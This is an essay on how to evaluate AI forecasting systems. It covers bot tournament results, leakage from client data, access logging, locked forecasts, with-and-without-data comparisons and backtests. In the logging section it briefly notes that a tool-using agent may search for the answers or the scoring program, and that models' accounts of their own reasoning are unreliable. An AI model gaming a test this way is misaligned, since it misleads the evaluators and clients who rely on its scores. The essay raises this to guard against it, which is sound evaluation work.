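On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. He finished ahead of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

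The result shows that a cheap system can now beat hundreds of human entrants over four months, but those entrants weren't necessarily the best forecasters available. Averaging scores over time also rewards quick updating, and a program can follow the news around the clock. That advantage is real, but it is of little use to a client who needs one forecast months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes such wins as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests.

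Metaculus runs a stricter comparison in its tournament for bots, the *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, which bars human help, allows each user one bot that can win prizes, and requires an explanation with every forecast. From January to April 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It also picked the ten bots for the comparison by their results on the other questions, so that it wouldn't favor bots that had been lucky on the 99.

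The professionals won narrowly. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots' combined forecast scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. It had scored −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still had a higher total than any single bot. Together with the cup results, this suggests that the best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

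A high rank in a single tournament can also come from gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in 2023 who thinks the next US presidential election is a coin toss and has to answer many questions that depend on it. If he answers 50% on every question, his average Brier score will be 0.25 and he has no hope of first place. If he answers as though one candidate were certain to win, he has an equal chance of scoring 0 (perfect) or 1, so his expected score is 0.5, twice as bad. An evaluator can guard against this by looking at several tournaments and at how many separate events decided the result.

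Betting profits are also a live record. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into about $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the platform's history. FutureSearch reports a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio. As with the Polymarket traders, we can't tell from profits alone whether they came from skill, luck or inside information.

### What live tests miss

One question in the bot tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Someone who could read Tesla's delivery records would have known most of the answer before the company published it. As far as anyone knows, no public bot had that access. But the tournament's rules provided no way to detect it, because a live test records when a forecast arrived and not what the forecaster had read.

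AI forecasters are already moving from tournaments into firms. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that hedge funds are among the quickest buyers, and that the start-up Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. Mantic also gives its system specialised, paywalled data that ordinary models can't access. Such data can be a lasting and legitimate advantage because Mantic can buy them for its next client too, whereas the system loses access to a client's own files when it works for someone else.

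Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI adviser read its mail, accounts and orders, and asks it each month for the probability of various events. On 3 March, the manufacturer's largest customer writes that it won't renew its contract. On 4 March, the adviser gives renewal a 3% chance, and on 20 March the companies announce the split. The forecast was useful and nobody cheated. But its score becomes misleading if the adviser's developer shows it to a new client as evidence of good judgement, or if the manufacturer relies on it when asking a question whose answer the adviser hasn't already read.

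This reasoning extrapolates from human advisers, such as the brokers whose analysts gained an advantage from executives' trading orders. AI advisers with similar access should benefit in the same way, but the size of the benefit has to be measured. It could be larger, because a program can read every message in a company while a broker hears only what a client tells him. It could be smaller if the program often overlooks or misreads the relevant message.

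Access is also easier to overlook with an AI adviser. A broker knows that he took a call, but a developer may not know which of a client's million documents affected a forecast. The system could also retain the information after the client disconnects it, if it keeps notes between sessions or the developer has trained the model on the client's files. If one adviser serves both a company and its supplier, the supplier's files may reveal the company's plans.

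Clients also ask some kinds of questions that live tests rarely cover. A manager may want to know what will happen to sales if the company raises its prices, but a test can score that conditional forecast only if the company raises them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Forecasts over many years also remain largely untested. An adviser's good score may therefore come from easier questions than the ones its client most wants answered.

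### Logging access and locking forecasts

To test an AI adviser that reads client data, the evaluator first needs a log of when each message or file became available to the system and when, if ever, the system opened it. Availability matters because the system can get a file's contents from a search index or an automatic summary without opening the file.

The mail server and the accounting system should write this log, because a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable, as the experiments on simulated ignorance suggested. An agent with tools may also look for the answers or the scoring program, so the evaluator should block its access to both and log any attempt to reach them.

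Before the test begins, the evaluator then decides when the client's systems could first contain information about each outcome, and locks a forecast before that time. For a board decision, this might be the day someone circulates the first draft of the proposal. For quarterly revenue, every order reveals a little more of the total, and the accounts may contain two thirds of it by the end of the second month. Only a revenue forecast locked before the quarter starts is free of this information.

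Early forecasts are less accurate even for an honest forecaster, so the evaluator should keep collecting later ones and score each stage separately. A system that improves gradually as an event approaches may just be following the news. If its score suddenly improves on the day the minutes arrive, which the evaluator can check in the log, access is the more likely reason.

### Comparing the same model with and without client data

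Researchers who study human analysts have to wait for a rule or job change to alter what the analysts can see, but a developer can wipe an AI adviser's memory and run the same model again with different access. The evaluator gives two copies of the adviser the same questions at the same time, with the same instructions and public search tools, but lets only one read the client's files. Both copies then answer a second set of questions about comparable companies that are not clients.

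Here is an invented example with average Brier scores.

| | Questions about the client | Questions about comparable non-clients |
|---|---|---|
| Without client data | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| With client data | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Improvement | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The files improved the score by 0.01 even on companies they weren't about, perhaps because they contain good research on the industry. The evaluator subtracts this general benefit from the improvement on the client's own questions:

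(0.20 − 0.10) − (0.21 − 0.20) = 0.09.

So access to the client's affairs lowered the adviser's score on the client's questions by 0.09. Without it, the score would have been 0.19 instead of 0.10. A little access can produce this difference. In the model of partial leaks, (1 − w)² = 0.10/0.19, so w is about 0.27, which means that moving every forecast a little over a quarter of the way to the outcome would be enough.

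The subtraction assumes that the client's files would have helped equally on both sets of questions if they had contained no information about the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie rely on a similar assumption when they use a clean model to measure leakage from training data. The assumption could easily be wrong here, because files about a company's history and products are more useful for forecasting that company than for forecasting another, even if they contain nothing about the outcome. If that background alone was worth 0.05 on the client's questions, access to outcomes accounts for only the remaining 0.05.

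A third copy of the adviser can help separate the effect of background information from the effect of seeing outcomes. The evaluator gives this copy the client's files as they stood before anyone began to discuss the decisions in question. If it scores 0.16, the background improves the score by about 0.04 and the newer files by about 0.06. Some of the newer files will contain ordinary news rather than outcomes, so, other things being equal, 0.06 is an upper estimate of the gain from seeing outcomes.

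The choice of non-client companies can bias the result the other way. If half of them buy from the client, the adviser can infer something about their sales from the client's order book. If this improved the non-client score by 0.05, the subtraction would leave only 0.05 as the effect of access, even though the adviser had seen private information about both groups. The comparison companies should therefore have no business with the client.

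The client's questions and the others must also be of the same kind. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions and found that topic affected scores much more than the choice between recent Claude models did. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports, while switching between the Claude models changed the average score by at most 0.009. If the client's questions were about production schedules and the others about lawsuits, a difference in topic could look like a difference in access. Easy questions are also a problem, because a score of 0.05 can't improve by 0.10.

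An evaluator also needs many questions. If the improvement typically varies by 0.20 from one question to the next, an estimate of 0.09 based on 50 independent questions in each group has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. With 200 in each group, the margin is about 0.04. Few companies make 200 separate forecastable decisions in a year, so a developer would have to combine results from several clients. It should name those clients before the test, since otherwise it could report only the ones that make the adviser look skilled.

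The average also doesn't show when the access occurred. The next table groups the same invented scores by when the forecasts were locked, at three stages before each announcement.

| Forecast locked | What the client's files contain | Client questions, without data | Client questions, with data | Due to access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days before | nothing about the decision | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
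| 30 days before | a draft recommendation | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 5 days before | minutes of the decision | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The last column again subtracts the 0.01 by which the files improved scores on non-client questions at each stage. Sixty days ahead, the adviser with client data is hardly better than the one without. A client who wants help before drafting any recommendation should expect a score near 0.20, although the average is 0.10.

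A company that will connect its own files can count the whole improvement as part of the service. A fund that will give the adviser only public information should look at the row without client data. The developer should publish all four scores because different buyers need different ones.

A buyer that plans to give the adviser access to its files should still ask how much the adviser adds to what they contain. The files may already include the finance director's forecast. If that forecast would have scored 0.09, the adviser's score of 0.10 is slightly worse than the buyer would get by copying it, just as ForecastBench's own models did worse than the market price they were given.

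### The privacy cost of the logs

Access logs create a second copy of sensitive information. A list showing that a chief executive exchanged forty messages with a merger lawyer in one weekend is inside information, even without the text of the messages. An outside evaluator who reads the log while the deal is still secret becomes an insider. The logs also cover employees' messages about illness, pay and complaints, which are irrelevant to the test.

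The client can limit the damage by keeping the log on its own systems and recording an identifier, times and a hash for each item instead of its contents. The evaluator needs the scores and lock times immediately but can wait until an outcome is public before checking the related files. She could then request a random sample of these files and any that arrived just before a large change in a forecast. Sampling makes the audit less complete, since a file outside the sample may have revealed the outcome.

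Comparing forecasts made with and without client data exposes less private information than sharing the log. The client can run both copies on its own systems and hand over only the forecasts. Because forecasts can also reveal secrets, the client should publish a hash of them before the announcements and release the forecasts afterward. The evaluator then learns how much the files helped, but not which ones. That is probably enough for a developer who wants to advertise a score, but an investigation into a suspected leak would need the log.

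### Live tests or corrected backtests?

Live tests take time that developers often don't have. A new entrant waits 50 days to join ForecastBench's main leaderboard, and by August 2026 only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions from July 2024 had resolved. By the time a system has a long live record, its developer has usually replaced it. Ye and colleagues point out that resolved questions come with an outcome and a past market price, and that in a replay, testers can immediately ask for the forecast the system would have made at any earlier date.

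But fast results can mislead. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions in which a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). The model's probabilities had been statistically adjusted, while the crowd's had not. Without the adjustment, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. An informal check on other questions didn't reproduce the result, and wrongly dated pages may have helped the model by leaking later information.

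Zhang and Stadie argue that researchers can keep backtests if they correct the scores using one defensible reference, such as a known cutoff or a clean model. This works for large differences. For example, if a careful correction raises a system's backtest score from 0.10 to 0.19, a buyer has learned something important in an afternoon.

The differences are much smaller at the top of the leaderboards, where Cassi and the superforecasters, each measured against the market price, differ by about 0.005 in Brier score. Most of the tests for leakage in released forecasting models could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more, so a correction for leakage could be wrong by several times the difference between the two. The live results can't separate them either, since the confidence interval for Cassi's advantage over the price runs from 0.006 to 0.040. That interval will narrow as more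 questions resolve, but adding backtest questions won't fix an error caused by a false assumption about leakage.

Backtests are better suited to choosing between versions of a system during development, while a claim that a system matches the best forecasters should rest on live results. Running both tests on the same system is also useful. If the system does much better in the backtest than on live questions of the same type and length, the developer should check for a leak before looking for an explanation in the model.

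Neither a live test nor a backtest is enough for advisers with client data unless the evaluator also varies their access to that data. A live test locks the forecast before the public knows the outcome, but the client may already know it. A backtest has an advantage here because stored messages carry delivery times and, unlike web pages, normally stay unchanged. An evaluator could replay last year's decisions with the mailbox cut off at different dates, using a model released before the outcomes became public. This would give a first estimate, within days, of how much access improves the forecasts. The live comparison could then test that estimate on decisions the client hasn't made yet.
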